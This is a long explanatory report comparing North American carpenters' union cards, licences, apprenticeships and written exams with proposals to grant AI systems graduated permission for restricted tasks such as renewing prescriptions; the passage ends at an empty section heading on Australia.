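# What the carpenters' union card shows about licensing AI systems for restricted tasks

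## What a licence, a certificate and a membership card each tell you

An occupational credential is any document or record showing that its holder has met some requirement. Governments, trade bodies, employers and unions all issue them. In 2021 about 22% of employed Americans held a government licence and a further 2% held only a certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2021 annual averages*. Many trades also rank their workers. An apprentice works under a trainer. A journeyman (or journey-level worker) counts as fully trained, earns the full rate and works without a trainer. Where a craft has masters, as in Germany, a master may run a business and train apprentices. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow both the credentials and the ranks, so that an AI system would earn wider permission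 in stages, with less supervision at each. This report calls that approach graduated authorisation. Whether the building trades are a good model for it depends on what their credentials record.

A carpenter can hold a valid, honestly obtained union card and be unable to hang a door. The United Brotherhood of Carpenters (2020), which organises the trade in the United States and Canada, counts pile drivers, floor coverers, millwrights and cabinetmakers as crafts of one trade. A member who has spent twenty years sinking steel piles for bridges may not have hung a door since his apprenticeship, though his card correctly shows his classification, craft and dues status.

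An AI system might pass a medical licensing exam, and its developer might then propose that it prescribe drugs. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US exam. Whoever decides on the proposal is in much the same position as a foreman reading the pile driver's card. Both have an accurate record, but it may or may not cover the task at hand.

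### Who issues the document, and what happens without it

A licence is legal permission to do work that the law forbids without it. A government agency issues it, usually a state agency in the United States. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) that a state may require doctors to have one. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) defines a licence as restricting both the occupational title and the work to licence holders.

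Working without a required licence is an offence. In California, unlicensed contracting is a misdemeanour that can bring six months in jail, a $5,000 fine or both, according to *Consequences of Contracting Without a License*, published by the state's licensing body for builders, the Contractors State License Board (CSLB). Administrative fines can reach $15,000. The CSLB says an unlicensed person commits the offence only by bidding more than $1,000, doing work that needs a permit, or employing anyone. Somebody who works alone and hangs a neighbour's bedroom door for $300 needs no licence.

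A certification states that a person or system met the certifying body's standard, but by itself it gives no legal permission. The National Governors Association distinguishes state certification, in which anyone may do the work but only certified people may use the title, from industry certification, in which a private body vouches for people based on their education, experience or membership. A worker who loses either kind may lose customers, or a job with an employer who requires it, but keeps the right to practise.

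A document's name is an unreliable guide to what it is. You can tell by asking what happens to a person who does the work without it. An American "certified nurse aide" cannot do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate, so the National Governors Association classes the certificate as a licence. What the Government of Alberta's *Trades in Alberta* calls compulsory certification is also effectively a licence, because only a certified journeyperson or a registered apprentice may lawfully do certain tasks in the trades concerned. Carpentry is on the province's optional list.

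Registration is much less demanding. The worker gives the government a name, an address and a description of their services, and the government adds them to a list. Working without registering is illegal, but nobody checks the worker's training. American states commonly use registration for construction contractors, so a homeowner who hires a "registered" builder may learn little more from the registration than the builder's name and address.

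A membership card, such as the carpenters' union card, shows that somebody belongs to the private association that issued it. Working without a union card is not a crime, and any consequence comes through a contract. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, a construction employer and a union may agree that workers must join after their seventh day on the job. But the union may press for a non-member's dismissal only over unpaid dues or initiation fees. An employer can still dismiss a carpenter for poor work, but the union cannot use the membership rule to do so. More than half the states ban such agreements. In the others, according to *Union dues* from the federal National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a worker can decline membership and pay only the share of dues spent on representation.

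### Restricted tasks, and who or what performs them

Licences differ in their scope of practice, which is the list of tasks and conditions they cover. A restricted task is one that the law or an organisation reserves for authorised people or systems. Renewing a prescription is a restricted task, and so is merging code into a bank's payment software if the bank lets only certain engineers do it.

Ontario's health law goes further than most by restricting particular acts and specifying which professions may perform each one. There are 14 of these "controlled acts", all of which carry a significant risk of harm, according to the College of Respiratory Therapists of Ontario's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*. One covers prescribing, dispensing, selling or compounding a drug. Eight of the province's 26 health-profession statutes authorise it, according to the Ontario College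 of Pharmacists' *Prescriptions from Other Healthcare Providers*, and regulations add conditions for each profession. The Government of Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* also allows delegation, so someone whose profession lacks the authority to do an act can sometimes do it lawfully if a person with that authority delegates it to them.

It is harder to say where a scope of practice ends than to list its main tasks. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), an interview, the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth recalled a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals software that recognised the faces of people barred from the premises. The state's board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms that he needed a licence. He told her that the months this would have taken put him out of business.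 Nebraska's guidance on when to license an occupation, quoted by the National Governors Association, sets four conditions, one of which is a clear boundary. The others are enough potential harm to justify restricting entry, practitioners who work too independently to be closely supervised, and work that people do not generally do for themselves. The supervision condition is relevant to graduated authorisation, where closer supervision at the start makes it acceptable to grant permission early.

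With AI, it is also less clear what would hold the permission. An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind tested on medical exams, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the model together with everything a company builds around it, including standing instructions, a patient database, filters and perhaps a pharmacist who reviews the output. An AI agent is a system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose them. It might open a patient's record, check for drug interactions and send the renewal to the pharmacy. An exam score normally belongs to a model, but permission to renew prescriptions would have to apply to a system or an agent, and a developer can replace the model inside either without changing the product's name.

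### Time served, knowledge and performance

You can't tell what someone did to get a licence just from knowing that they hold one. Benjamin Shimberg, whose definition appears in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Licensing, certification and registration*, described licensing as permission that an agency grants after finding that an applicant has a "minimum degree of competency". Agencies assess this competency in several ways. According to CareerOneStop's *Licensed occupations*, getting an American licence usually involves training, a logged amount of work experience and an exam, and most of the exams assess knowledge.

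Logged experience means completing a required number of hours, years or cases, whatever their quality. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, considered the medical version, which counts how often a doctor has done a procedure. A count avoids arguments about whose patients were sicker or which member of the team was responsible, and a large body of research associates higher volume with better care. But the count alone, he wrote, "offers no assurance that the activity was conducted properly". Hours are therefore reasonable evidence about a group of workers but rather weak evidence about any one of them, since four thousand hours of carpentry can include hanging four hundred doors or none.

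A knowledge test, such as a multiple-choice exam, covers what the candidate can state or select. It is cheap, every candidate can face the same questions, and the marking is hard to dispute, but someone who has read carefully about doors may do well on it. In a performance test, the candidate does the task and somebody inspects the result. This makes a false pass, where a candidate gets the credential without being able to do the work, much less likely. However, the result is only reliable for the task tested. Hanging a light interior door well is weak evidence that a candidate can hang a steel fire door. Researchers on medical testing found this long ago. The 2010 review *The assessment of professional competence* lists among the field's best-documented findings that competence is specific, and that skill at one problem predicts skill at the next less well than examiners would like.

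### Miller's four levels

George Miller arranged the possibilities in a pyramid that medical schools still use. Its four levels, from the bottom, are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". Miller proposed it in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990) in response to schools that tested students' knowledge heavily but seldom looked at how they would behave with a patient, according to *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019). Other fields, including librarianship, have since borrowed the levels, though *A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* cautions that the parallel with clinical skills is limited. The levels fit carpentry fairly well.

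A carpenter who "knows" can pick the usual gap between a door and its frame from four printed options. One who "knows how" can look at a drawing of an opening that leans to the left and explain where the packing should go and why the hinge side comes first. At the next level, the carpenter "shows how" by hanging a door in a mock wall at a training centre while an examiner checks it with a spirit level. The top level is what the same carpenter does on an ordinary working day with nobody watching. An inspector could assess this by making an unannounced visit to try the latches on doors the carpenter hung last month.

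Most performance tests assess candidates at the "shows how" level, because candidates know they are being tested. Norcini counts observation as evidence of what a doctor does only if it is routine or covert. Such evidence is scarce. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning* reviewed studies of digitally taught practical skills. Of these, 42 measured whether health and social care students could show a skill, but none measured whether they used it independently in a clinic afterwards.

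Two complications make it hard to treat the pyramid as a ranking in which higher is simply better. First, the advantage of watching real practice over testing is, in Norcini's words, a "sensible but still unproved assumption". Second, results from real work depend on more than the worker's skill. A door may stick because the framer left the opening crooked, and a patient may die under an excellent cardiologist who takes the hardest cases. One worker's record also means little until it covers many doors or patients.

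Witheridge and colleagues raise the other complication, that watching behaviour can miss the reasoning behind it. Medical schools test the third level with timed stations at which students examine a patient, often an actor, while an examiner fills in a checklist. In one study they cite, of 65 fourth-year students, scores on these stations did not correlate with scores for diagnostic reasoning. The reasoning hardly matters when a carpenter hangs a door, since a door that closes properly has been hung properly. It matters a great deal in prescribing, because someone who reaches the right answer by bad reasoning may get it wrong when the next patient has failing kidneys.

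### Five questions to ask of any credential

Miller's levels grade evidence but don't determine what someone should be allowed to do based on it. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) extends Miller's pyramid to include the decision to hand work over to a learner. Five questions cover both the evidence and the permission when comparing a union card with a permit for an AI system.

1. What did the test cover?
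2. Who did the testing?
3. Which tasks does the permission cover?
4. When does it lapse?
5. Who can withdraw it?

Miller's four levels can be used to classify what a test covered. Time served falls outside them, because logged hours don't establish any of the four without a further check. It also matters who did the testing, because testers have interests. Allensworth points out that most members of licensing boards belong to the profession they license, so the people who understand the work best also gain from keeping others out of it. A developer that tests its own AI system has the opposite interest, because it gains from letting the system in. Finally, it matters which tasks the permission covers, because competence is specific, and a permission for "carpentry" or "medicine" is nearly always wider than anything the examiner saw.

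A lapse date matters for people because skills fade and building codes change, usually over years. An AI system can change in an afternoon, when the developer installs a new model, but a permission with a fixed expiry date would remain valid until that date. An expiry rule for AI might therefore have to cover changes in the system as well as the passage of time.

A state board can revoke a licence, a certifying body can cancel its certificate, and a union can end a membership. It is harder to say whom a board should pursue when a chatbot does legal work, such as drafting a contract. In an interview with Marketplace, Allensworth wonders whether it should be the person who typed the request or the company that built the model. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association for professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece that proposes leaving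 the algorithm unlicensed and putting the duties on the organisations that develop and deploy it. These duties would include accuracy testing, human oversight, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm. A board would then have no licence to revoke, and stopping the system would mean acting against the company.

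## The carpenters' union card in North America

A carpenter can reach journey level in the United Brotherhood of Carpenters by completing an apprenticeship of about four years, with thousands of hours on building sites and several hundred in class, or by joining as an experienced worker after whatever check the local union makes. Both routes lead to the same classification on the card, "journeyman".

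### The apprenticeship

Joint committees with equal numbers of union and employer representatives run the apprenticeships. Their template is the United Brotherhood of Carpenters' *National Guidelines for Apprenticeship Standards* (2005), which the US Department of Labor certified. Each local committee fills in its own numbers and registers the completed standards with a federal or state agency.

The entry requirements are modest. *Apprenticeship Program Standards* (2023), from the Washington State UBC joint apprenticeship and training committee (JATC), requires applicants to be at least 18, or 17 with a parent's consent. They need no schooling but must be able to climb ladders and carry 50 pounds. The committee scores each applicant on a skills assessment, and anyone with at least 60 points may get an interview and a place on a ranked list. Those it selects must pass a drug test and own the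 basic tools.

The national guidelines then set a minimum of 5,200 hours of supervised work over four years. That is two and a half years of forty-hour weeks, which leaves room for gaps between construction jobs. The guidelines divide the apprenticeship into eight periods of 650 to 1,000 hours. Pay starts at 60% of the journeyman's rate and rises by five percentage points each period to 95%. Apprentices also attend at least 144 hours of class a year, outside working hours.

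These numbers vary among the regional councils, which supervise the local unions. Apprentices in the Central Midwest attend class for one week every three months, or 160 hours a year, according to CMW Carpenters' *Frequently Asked Questions*. NASRCC's *Lifelong Training* puts the work requirement in the North Atlantic states at nearly 6,000 hours. The Mid-America Carpenters Regional Council's *Become A Union Carpenter Today* lists apprentice pay from 40% to 80% of the journeyman's rate.

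Under the United Brotherhood of Carpenters guidelines, the employer sends the apprenticeship committee a monthly report on what the apprentice has done and how well. Every six months the committee reviews the apprentice's progress on the job and in class, then advances the apprentice, extends the current period or cancels the agreement. During an initial probation, either side can end the agreement without giving a reason. After that, the committee needs good cause to cancel it and must first give the apprentice a chance to improve.

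The eight periods are pay grades, however, and reaching a new one does not give an apprentice a new list of permitted tasks. The employer decides what each apprentice can safely do and which journeymen can supervise. Anyone who wants to copy this system for AI would therefore have to write their own rules for which tasks are permitted at each stage, since the periods cover only hours and wages.

Once the apprentice has finished the course of study and at least the minimum hours, the committee certifies completion and notifies the local union, which can then reclassify the member. The guidelines are not entirely consistent about whether the certificate requires proof of proficiency. They define "work processes" as tasks in which an apprentice must demonstrate proficiency before getting the certificate, but the clause on completion mentions only the course and the hours. It includes no final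 practical test, so any proof of proficiency has to come from the monthly reports, the classes and the six-monthly reviews.

### Hours, skills or both

Federal regulation 29 CFR 29.5 lets the sponsor, which for the carpenters is the joint committee, choose among three ways of measuring an apprenticeship. In a time-based programme, the apprentice completes a fixed amount of work, at least 2,000 hours according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). In a competency-based programme, the apprentice demonstrates each skill and the sponsor verifies it. This apprentice must still learn on the job, but the regulation sets no number of hours. A hybrid programme requires both a minimum number of hours and a demonstration of the skills. The current rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires each apprentice's written agreement to state the hours, the skills or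 both.

The choice of approach determines what a completion certificate shows. A purely time-based certificate shows that the apprentice served the required time and went through the periodic reviews that every programme must hold. A competency-based certificate is closer to a pass in a performance test, though the sponsor marks it. The carpenters' programme appears to be a hybrid because its term is a range, 5,200 to 8,000 hours. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Training Approaches* (2026), hybrid programmes commonly use a range of hours so that quick learners can finish near the minimum.

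That circular, issued in March 2026, also removed several limits that the Department had imposed since 2015. Credit for earlier experience can now exceed half of the training. A competency-based apprentice no longer has to stay registered for twelve months, and no apprentice has to work for the sponsor for six months before receiving a certificate. The Department removed these limits because the regulation itself contained none of them.

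Fewer minimum times leave more to the sponsor's judgement of what an apprentice can do. The U.S. Department of Labor encourages sponsors to consider a final assessment of whether the apprentice can demonstrate the occupation's skills, but does not require one. It also recommends that the registering agency look carefully at the records of anyone who finishes after less than six months with the sponsor. That review would catch a sponsor that kept poor records, but perhaps not one that kept good records of lenient assessments.

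### No master grade

The union's card shows whether a member is classified as an apprentice or a journeyman, and the national guidelines describe no grade above journeyworker. The federal definition that the U.S. Department of Labor quotes leaves little room for a higher grade, because it already describes a journeyworker as someone whom the industry recognises as "having mastered the skills and competencies required for the occupation".

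Experienced journeymen can move into other jobs or union offices rather than a higher rank. A foreman directs a crew for an employer, and a shop steward represents the union on a site. The New York City District Council of Carpenters' *Bylaws* (2022) require stewards to have five years at journey level and pass a certification class. The National Construction Council's *Advanced Training Opportunities* lists leadership courses that the union's Canadian arm offers to journey-level members. The three-step ladder that ends in a master therefore describes German carpentry better than the American union.

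### Joining at journey level

Experienced carpenters can skip the apprenticeship. NASRCC's *A great trade. A great opportunity* invites them to join as journey-level members and tells them to ask their local union how to apply. It directs anyone who does "not quite meet the standards for a journey-level carpenter" to the apprenticeship but does not list the standards. CMW Carpenters tell experienced applicants to contact a council office and arrange an interview. Neither council mentions references or past pay as a condition, though a local union could ask for both.

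Some recruits do have to demonstrate their skills. In April 2026, the North Atlantic council advertised a four-hour event at its Syracuse local (NASRCC, *Showcase Your Skills At The Carpenters Union Try-Outs*, 2026). Recruits were to bring their own hand tools and a hard hat. This sounds like a performance test, but the notice lists no tasks or pass mark and does not specify whether success leads to journey level or to an apprenticeship.

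Washington's rules are stricter with at least some experienced applicants. Somebody with 4,000 documented hours in the occupation can bypass the usual selection, but the apprenticeship committee then evaluates them and places them at a suitable point in the apprenticeship. The Washington State UBC JATC's *Request for Revision of Standards* (2023) proposed accepting those hours only on "undisputable documenting evidence". Some workers recruited in a union organising drive seem to need no apprenticeship, since the state's rules provide for evaluating those who do not qualify as journey-level, which implies that others do qualify.

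Two carpenters whose cards show the same classification may have been assessed very differently, one through eight reviews over four years and the other through an interview. The union also has an interest in admitting applicants. The *Local 1325 Trade Rules and Bylaws* (2018), from the carpenters' local in Edmonton, Canada, require delegates to report how many members the council has recruited and how many came in with each newly signed contractor. A union that has just persuaded a contractor to sign has good reason to admit the existing crew, and strict testing might upset the deal. This is a reason to find out what the checks are, though it doesn't show that they are lax.

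### What a scan of the card shows

The union's current card is plastic, with a code that an employer can scan with a phone. The scan opens a record in the union's training database, which the union's training fund updates whenever a member completes a course or earns a qualification. The United Brotherhood of Carpenters' *Training Verification Card Fact Sheet* lists the contents. They rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

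| Item in the record | What stands behind it | Did anyone observe the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, photo if available, ID number, local union, initiation date | The union's membership file | No |
| Union status and the date to which dues are paid | Payments and membership decisions | No |
| Craft | The branch of the trade in which the union lists the member | Not necessarily |
| Classification | A completed apprenticeship, or the local union's decision to admit at journey level | Yes for apprentices, through reports and reviews; for direct entrants it depends on the local |
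| Training and qualifications | Courses completed | Depends on the course |
| Welding certifications | A test weld | Yes |
| Certificates from third parties | The outside body's requirements | Depends on the body |

The welding line is the clearest evidence of skill on the card, because a welder earns it by making a weld that somebody then examines. Training courses are harder to judge. The union's guidelines describe apprentice instruction as a mix of classroom and hands-on teaching, with tests that the instructor marks, so a foreman can't tell from a course title alone whether the member hung a door in the workshop or watched someone else do it.

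Different parts of the record also lapse at different times. Some training expires, and if all of it has, the scan shows the message "No Current Training History". The fact sheet does not link this message to any change in the holder's classification. Membership depends on dues. In New York the council issues separate working cards every quarter, and its rule on issuing them requires only that the member has paid all dues, fines and assessments. Keeping a working card therefore depends on payment, regardless of whether the carpenter can still do the work.

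### How a cardholder can lack the skill

Direct entry is the most obvious route to a false pass, since a short interview can miss a gap that four years of supervised work would probably expose. But an apprenticeship can leave gaps too. The national guidelines say the committee "shall attempt" to give each apprentice experience in all the work processes, and elsewhere that it must make every effort "as job assignments permit". Washington publishes approximate hours for each kind of work, but they are neither a minimum nor a maximum. A cabinetmaker's schedule there includes 190 to 300 hours of laying, matching and cutting veneers, but an apprentice whose shop rarely uses veneer could reach 5,200 hours with far fewer hours of veneer work.

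Contractors specialise, as NASRCC explains, so someone apprenticed to a firm that builds concrete forms will mostly build concrete forms. Committees can transfer apprentices to other employers to vary their training, and the national guidelines give them full power to do so. But they can only transfer people to work that exists, and they also have to keep their apprentices employed.

Carpenters continue to specialise after their apprenticeship, and a pile driver may spend twenty years on bridges. Under one committee's rules in Washington, a journeyman who wants to change occupations, such as a pile driver who wants to become a cabinetmaker, has to go through an evaluation. The committee then registers that person as an apprentice in the new occupation, at whatever stage their previous experience justifies.

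The card shows the holder's craft beside the classification, which counts somewhat in its favour. A foreman who reads both lines can tell a pile driver from a cabinetmaker. But the union's *Carpenters (General)* page describes a craft that covers roofs, scaffolding and fine trim, and the card need not show which of these the holder has done recently. A carpenter who last hung a door fifteen years ago may be slow at it, or may never have used current hardware.

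None of these documents records how often journeymen are unable to do a job, so they do not show that union carpenters are often unskilled. Four years of reviewed work is also much more than many employers require.

### Hiring halls and the foreman's decision

An employer rarely has to rely on the card alone. Many carpenters find work through a hiring hall, through which the union refers members to employers. The hall keeps an out-of-work list and tries to match people to jobs. CMW Carpenters send automated calls and texts to members with suitable qualifications, and also let members approach contractors themselves.

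The matching depends partly on what members report. EASRCC, a council covering the eastern states from New Jersey to North Carolina, dispatches members using its *Carpenter Skills Form*, which has 28 boxes to tick, including "Doors & Hardware". The council requires documents only for certificates from outside the union's training centres, so members can tick the box for doors based on their own opinion of their skill. Lying is risky, and the Edmonton local's code of ethics forbids members to misrepresent their qualifications or abilities, but an honest carpenter can still overestimate how well they hang doors.

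The New York City District Council of Carpenters' *Changes to Out of Work List Rules Effective September 1, 2025* (2025) removes the thirty-day delay for adding certified skills to a member's profile but keeps it for other skills. The delay presumably makes it harder to claim a skill just because a job requiring it has come up.

The more important check comes when the carpenter reaches the site. The National Labor Relations Board once considered a hiring-hall agreement lawful only if it explicitly preserved the employer's right to reject any applicant. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to uphold that as a blanket requirement in 1961, so the strength of the check depends on the contract. A plasterers' agreement in Law Insider's *Hiring Hall*, an online collection of contract clauses, leaves the employer "full freedom to employ, reject and discharge" anyone the hall refers. IATSE Local 675's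 *Hiring Hall Rules 2022* (2022) has a similar rule for stagehands, subject to the terms of the collective agreement.

The evidence for carpenters is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In the Fifth Circuit's *Nat'l Labor Relations Bd. v. Millwrights' Local 2232* (1960), the contract of a local affiliated with the carpenters' union gave the millwright foreman the exclusive right to hire and fire. The union's bylaws required foremen who were members to hire only other members. These foremen could therefore consider only cardholders, but they chose which cardholders to hire. The court was concerned with discrimination against non-members, but the arrangement also shows how the trade separated the decision about who was eligible from the decision about whom to hire.

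A more recent New York agreement went further and gave contractors "full mobility", meaning that they could hire without using the out-of-work list. According to *The Cement League*, a National Labor Relations Board decision, contractors who deliberately broke the rules on staffing, wages or benefits could lose this freedom and have to take at least half their workers from the list. This penalty makes sense only if contractors care a lot about choosing their own carpenters.

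Other contracts give the employer less choice in hiring. A carpenters' agreement, also in Law Insider's *Hiring Hall*, forbids employers to hire union members directly and requires a referral slip before anyone starts work. The Alberta Regional Council of Carpenters & Allied Workers sets an order of layoffs that reverses the order of dispatch, so members from outside the area are laid off before local ones. An employer following that order might have to keep a weaker carpenter and lay off a better one. The order applies only to layoffs for lack of work, not to dismissals for poor work.

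The union also has a commercial reason to send people who can do the job. The preamble to the Carpenters 46 Northern California Counties' *Carpenters Master Agreement* (2014) says both sides will judge the agreement by whether union contractors win work. Contractors who pay the full journeyman's rate for badly hung doors will lose bids, and the union will lose jobs as a result. This works against the incentive to admit members freely, although the union benefits from a new member immediately, while contractors may not lose bids until years later.

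### After a dismissal

When a foreman dismisses a carpenter for hanging doors badly, that protects the site, but it is less clear that it protects anyone else. New York's rule on working cards covers debts, not dismissals, so a carpenter with paid-up dues would still qualify for the next quarter's card. Since September 2025 the council has also stopped counting jobs of one shift or less as referrals, so someone sent home on the first day seems to keep their place on the list. This is fair to a worker whose job ended early, but it also weakens the effect of an immediate rejection.

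Some other trades do keep count of dismissals. Under the Canadian Boilermakers' *Work Rules and Dispatch Procedures* (2026), a member who quits or loses two consecutive jobs for cause must explain this to the union's business manager. IATSE Local 15's *Dispatch Rules* (2023) are harsher on stagehands. A worker can permanently lose access to the hiring hall if, within seven years, three employers dismiss them for just cause or tell the hall not to send them again. The hall's board can also remove someone for being unable to work safely. These rules combine different employers' judgements in a shared record, but they govern access to jobs through the hall, and a worker who loses that access may still be a union member.

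The carpenters can do most about lack of skill during the apprenticeship, when a committee can hold an apprentice back or cancel the agreement. After reclassification the six-monthly reviews stop, and it is left to individual foremen to notice who lacks skill. That arrangement is reasonable in a trade where a foreman can see on the first morning whether a door closes.

### Which of these checks an AI system would lack

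A customer could still refuse to buy an AI system, or stop using it, but this would be much less effective than the foreman's refusal. A bad carpenter spoils a few doors on one site before someone notices. An AI system that renews prescriptions for a chain of clinics could make the same mistake at every clinic on the same day, and a wrong renewal may look exactly like a right one until a patient becomes ill. A clinic would therefore need somebody to review samples of the output.

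The form for an AI system would also be filled in by its developer, which wants the business. A carpenter who has never hung a door has reasons to leave that box blank, including to avoid the embarrassment of being sent home. The developer would bear some of the cost of a false claim, through lost customers or lawsuits, but perhaps much later than a carpenter who loses the day's wages.

Finally, an AI system would have no hiring hall to connect one customer's complaint with another's. The boilermakers and stagehands can count a worker's dismissals because the worker is the same named person at every job. But two clinics may use the same model under different product names, or different models under the same name. To apply an equivalent of the stagehands' three-employer rule, a regulator would have to identify the exact system and version each time, and require customers to report when they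 stopped using it and why.

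## Written exams and paper qualifications for carpenters

Most American states license the contractor's business, not the individual carpenter, so a homeowner who insists on a licensed contractor may still get a carpenter whom no government has tested. In California the licence depends on written exams, but only one person in the firm has to pass them.

### One pass for a whole firm in California

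California has separate licences for framing and rough carpentry (class C-5) and for cabinets, millwork and finish carpentry (class C-6). According to CSLB's *Steps to Becoming a Licensed Contractor* (2025), each licence needs a "qualifying individual" who directly supervises and controls the firm's construction work. This person must be at least 18, have four years of journey-level experience in that class within the last ten years, and pass the exams. An older edition of the same document states that applicants who lack the experience may choose another person who has it, so the owner of a licensed carpentry firm doesn't need any carpentry experience.

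CSLB's *Step 3* gives credit only for time spent as a journeyman, foreman, supervising employee, contractor or owner-builder. It counts anyone who has completed an apprenticeship as a journeyman, so a completion certificate is enough regardless of the holder's skill. Training or a degree can replace up to three of the four required years of experience, according to the Contractors Intelligence School, which prepares candidates for the exams. At least one year must be hands-on work.

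The board checks this experience through documents. Somebody with firsthand knowledge of the applicant's work fills in CSLB's *Certification of Work Experience*, which carries a warning that knowingly filing a false document is a felony. The applicant may also need supporting records. CSLB's *Summary of Acceptable Documentation to Verify Work Experience* (2026) lists building permits, signed contracts, itemised invoices and an employer's description of the applicant's duties. A permit must come with a statement of what the applicant did, since the permit alone shows only that a job took place. These checks should catch most applicants who invent their experience, but they are much less likely to catch someone who has done four years of poor work.

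Applicants then sit two written exams, one on the trade and one on law and business, as RocketCert's *Requirements & steps* explains. The law and business exam covers topics such as contracts, insurance and employing people. A contractor who gets these wrong can leave an injured worker without cover, even if the carpentry is good. Neither exam requires the candidate to build anything, so in Miller's terms a pass shows that the qualifying individual "knows" or "knows how".

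An active licence lasts two years, and renewing it does not require retaking the exams. If the qualifying individual leaves, the firm has 90 days to replace them. The CSLB can suspend or revoke the licence, which stops the business from contracting, but its carpenters can still work for another firm.

California's arrangement resembles the proposal to leave an algorithm unlicensed and put the duties on the company that uses it. It relies on the qualifying individual being able to supervise the work. A competent supervisor can inspect the work of a dozen carpenters on site, but a pharmacist who qualified a firm in the same way could check only a few of the several thousand prescriptions its AI system renewed each day. A regulator who copied California would probably have to limit how much work one qualifying individual could cover.

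### Canada's Red Seal exam

Carpenters in Canada can earn the Red Seal, an endorsement on a provincial or territorial trade certificate, by passing an exam based on a national standard. Trade certification for carpenters is compulsory only in Quebec, according to *Job requirements Journeyman/woman Carpenter near Montréal (QC)* from Job Bank, the federal government's employment service. Elsewhere in Canada, a carpenter who fails the exam can keep working in the trade.

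A national committee of worker and employer representatives develops the exam, and the pass mark is 70%, according to the Saskatchewan Apprenticeship and Trade Certification Commission's *Carpenter Interprovincial Journeyperson Examination Information* (2026). Red Seal's *Carpenter* divides the 100 questions by part of the trade, with 20 on framing, 16 on concrete and 14 on interior finishing. All are multiple choice, and Alberta Apprenticeship and Industry Training (2024) gives candidates four hours.

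Alberta's breakdown assigns five questions to installing exterior doors and windows and four to interior ones. A candidate could get all nine wrong and still pass by answering 70 of the other 91 correctly. If each question has four options, a candidate who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 can expect to guess ten correctly and reach the 70 needed to pass.

An apprentice in Saskatchewan can sit the exam after four years and 7,200 hours. An experienced worker who never did an apprenticeship needs six years and 10,800 hours. The Saskatchewan Apprenticeship and Trade Certification Commission offers neither group a practical exam. This matters less for apprentices, because other people have trained and supervised them for four years. The evidence of an experienced worker's skill is logged hours and a multiple-choice exam. This route is still more uniform than direct entry to the carpenters'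 union, because everyone who wants a Red Seal has to pass the same kind of exam.

The Red Seal endorsement does not expire. A carpenter who passed in 1996 and has built concrete forms ever since holds the same endorsement as one who passed last month. The province or territory that issued the certificate can cancel it, for instance if the candidate cheated, but it does not check whether the holder can still do the work.

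### What a pass is worth

A pass is useful to a foreman only if competent carpenters pass more often than incompetent ones. Suppose 100 candidates sit an exam and 60 of them are competent. If 95% of the competent candidates and 30% of the others pass, then 57 competent and 12 incompetent carpenters pass. A foreman who hires only from those 69 cuts the risk of getting an incompetent carpenter from 40% to 17%. Three competent carpenters fail, perhaps because they read slowly.

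Now suppose that 95% of both groups pass.

| Pass rates | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Total passes | Share of passes who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the competent, 30% of the rest | 57 | 12 | 69 | 83% |
| 95% of both groups | 57 | 38 | 95 | 60% |

Of the candidates who pass the easier exam, 60% are competent, the same share as among all 100 candidates, so the foreman does no better by choosing from those who pass than by choosing from everyone at random. Yet the organisers could truthfully advertise that 95% of competent carpenters pass, the same percentage as for the better exam.

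The odds that someone who has passed is competent are the odds before the exam multiplied by the ratio of the competent group's pass rate to the incompetent group's. Here the odds before the exam are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and the ratio of pass rates is 95 to 30, or about 3.17. The odds after a pass are therefore 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If both groups pass at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

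The share of candidates who are competent also matters. If only 20 of the 100 were competent, the better exam would pass 19 of them and 24 of the other 80, so a carpenter who passed would more likely than not be incompetent. This is a decent argument for making candidates log thousands of hours first, which probably raises the share who are competent.

These figures are invented, and the 30% would be the hardest to measure. Someone would have to follow people who passed the exam to their building sites, inspect what they built and work out how many should have failed. Studies of licensing and quality usually compare whole trades or regions, so they cannot provide this figure. The same figure is missing when a developer reports an AI system's exam score.

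### The case for written exams

A hundred candidates can sit a four-hour paper in one hall with a few invigilators. A practical exam for the same hundred would need workshops, timber and enough examiners to watch them all. For a voluntary certificate in a trade with modest wages, that cost could put off many of the people who ought to take it.

Written exams are also hard to bias. The same multiple-choice answers get the same mark whether the candidate is the examiner's nephew or a stranger with a foreign accent. This matters a lot in a trade where the people who judge newcomers may soon compete with them for work. The questions can still be unfair, for example if the wording confuses people who learned the trade in another language, but a committee can find and rewrite a bad question more easily than it can find a prejudiced examiner.

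Some knowledge is easier to check on paper than on site. A carpenter may hang a fire door that swings and latches perfectly but has too wide a gap around it to hold back smoke, and a foreman who tries the handle will not notice. A written question about the permitted gap would at least show whether the carpenter knows the rule. Written questions can also test knowledge of scaffold loads and what to do on finding old insulation that might contain asbestos, since these hazards may not come up during an afternoon of watching someone work.

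This argument would favour the Red Seal exam more strongly if the exam tested codes and safe methods in depth. Three of its 100 questions cover safety-related activities and five cover interpreting documents. Codes and safe methods presumably come up under other headings too, but the exam has a single pass mark, so a candidate can miss all three safety questions and still pass. A separate pass mark for safety would prevent this at almost no cost.

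Another advantage of a central exam is that the candidate's own college does not mark it. Australia learned at considerable expense why this matters.

### Australia's cancelled qualifications

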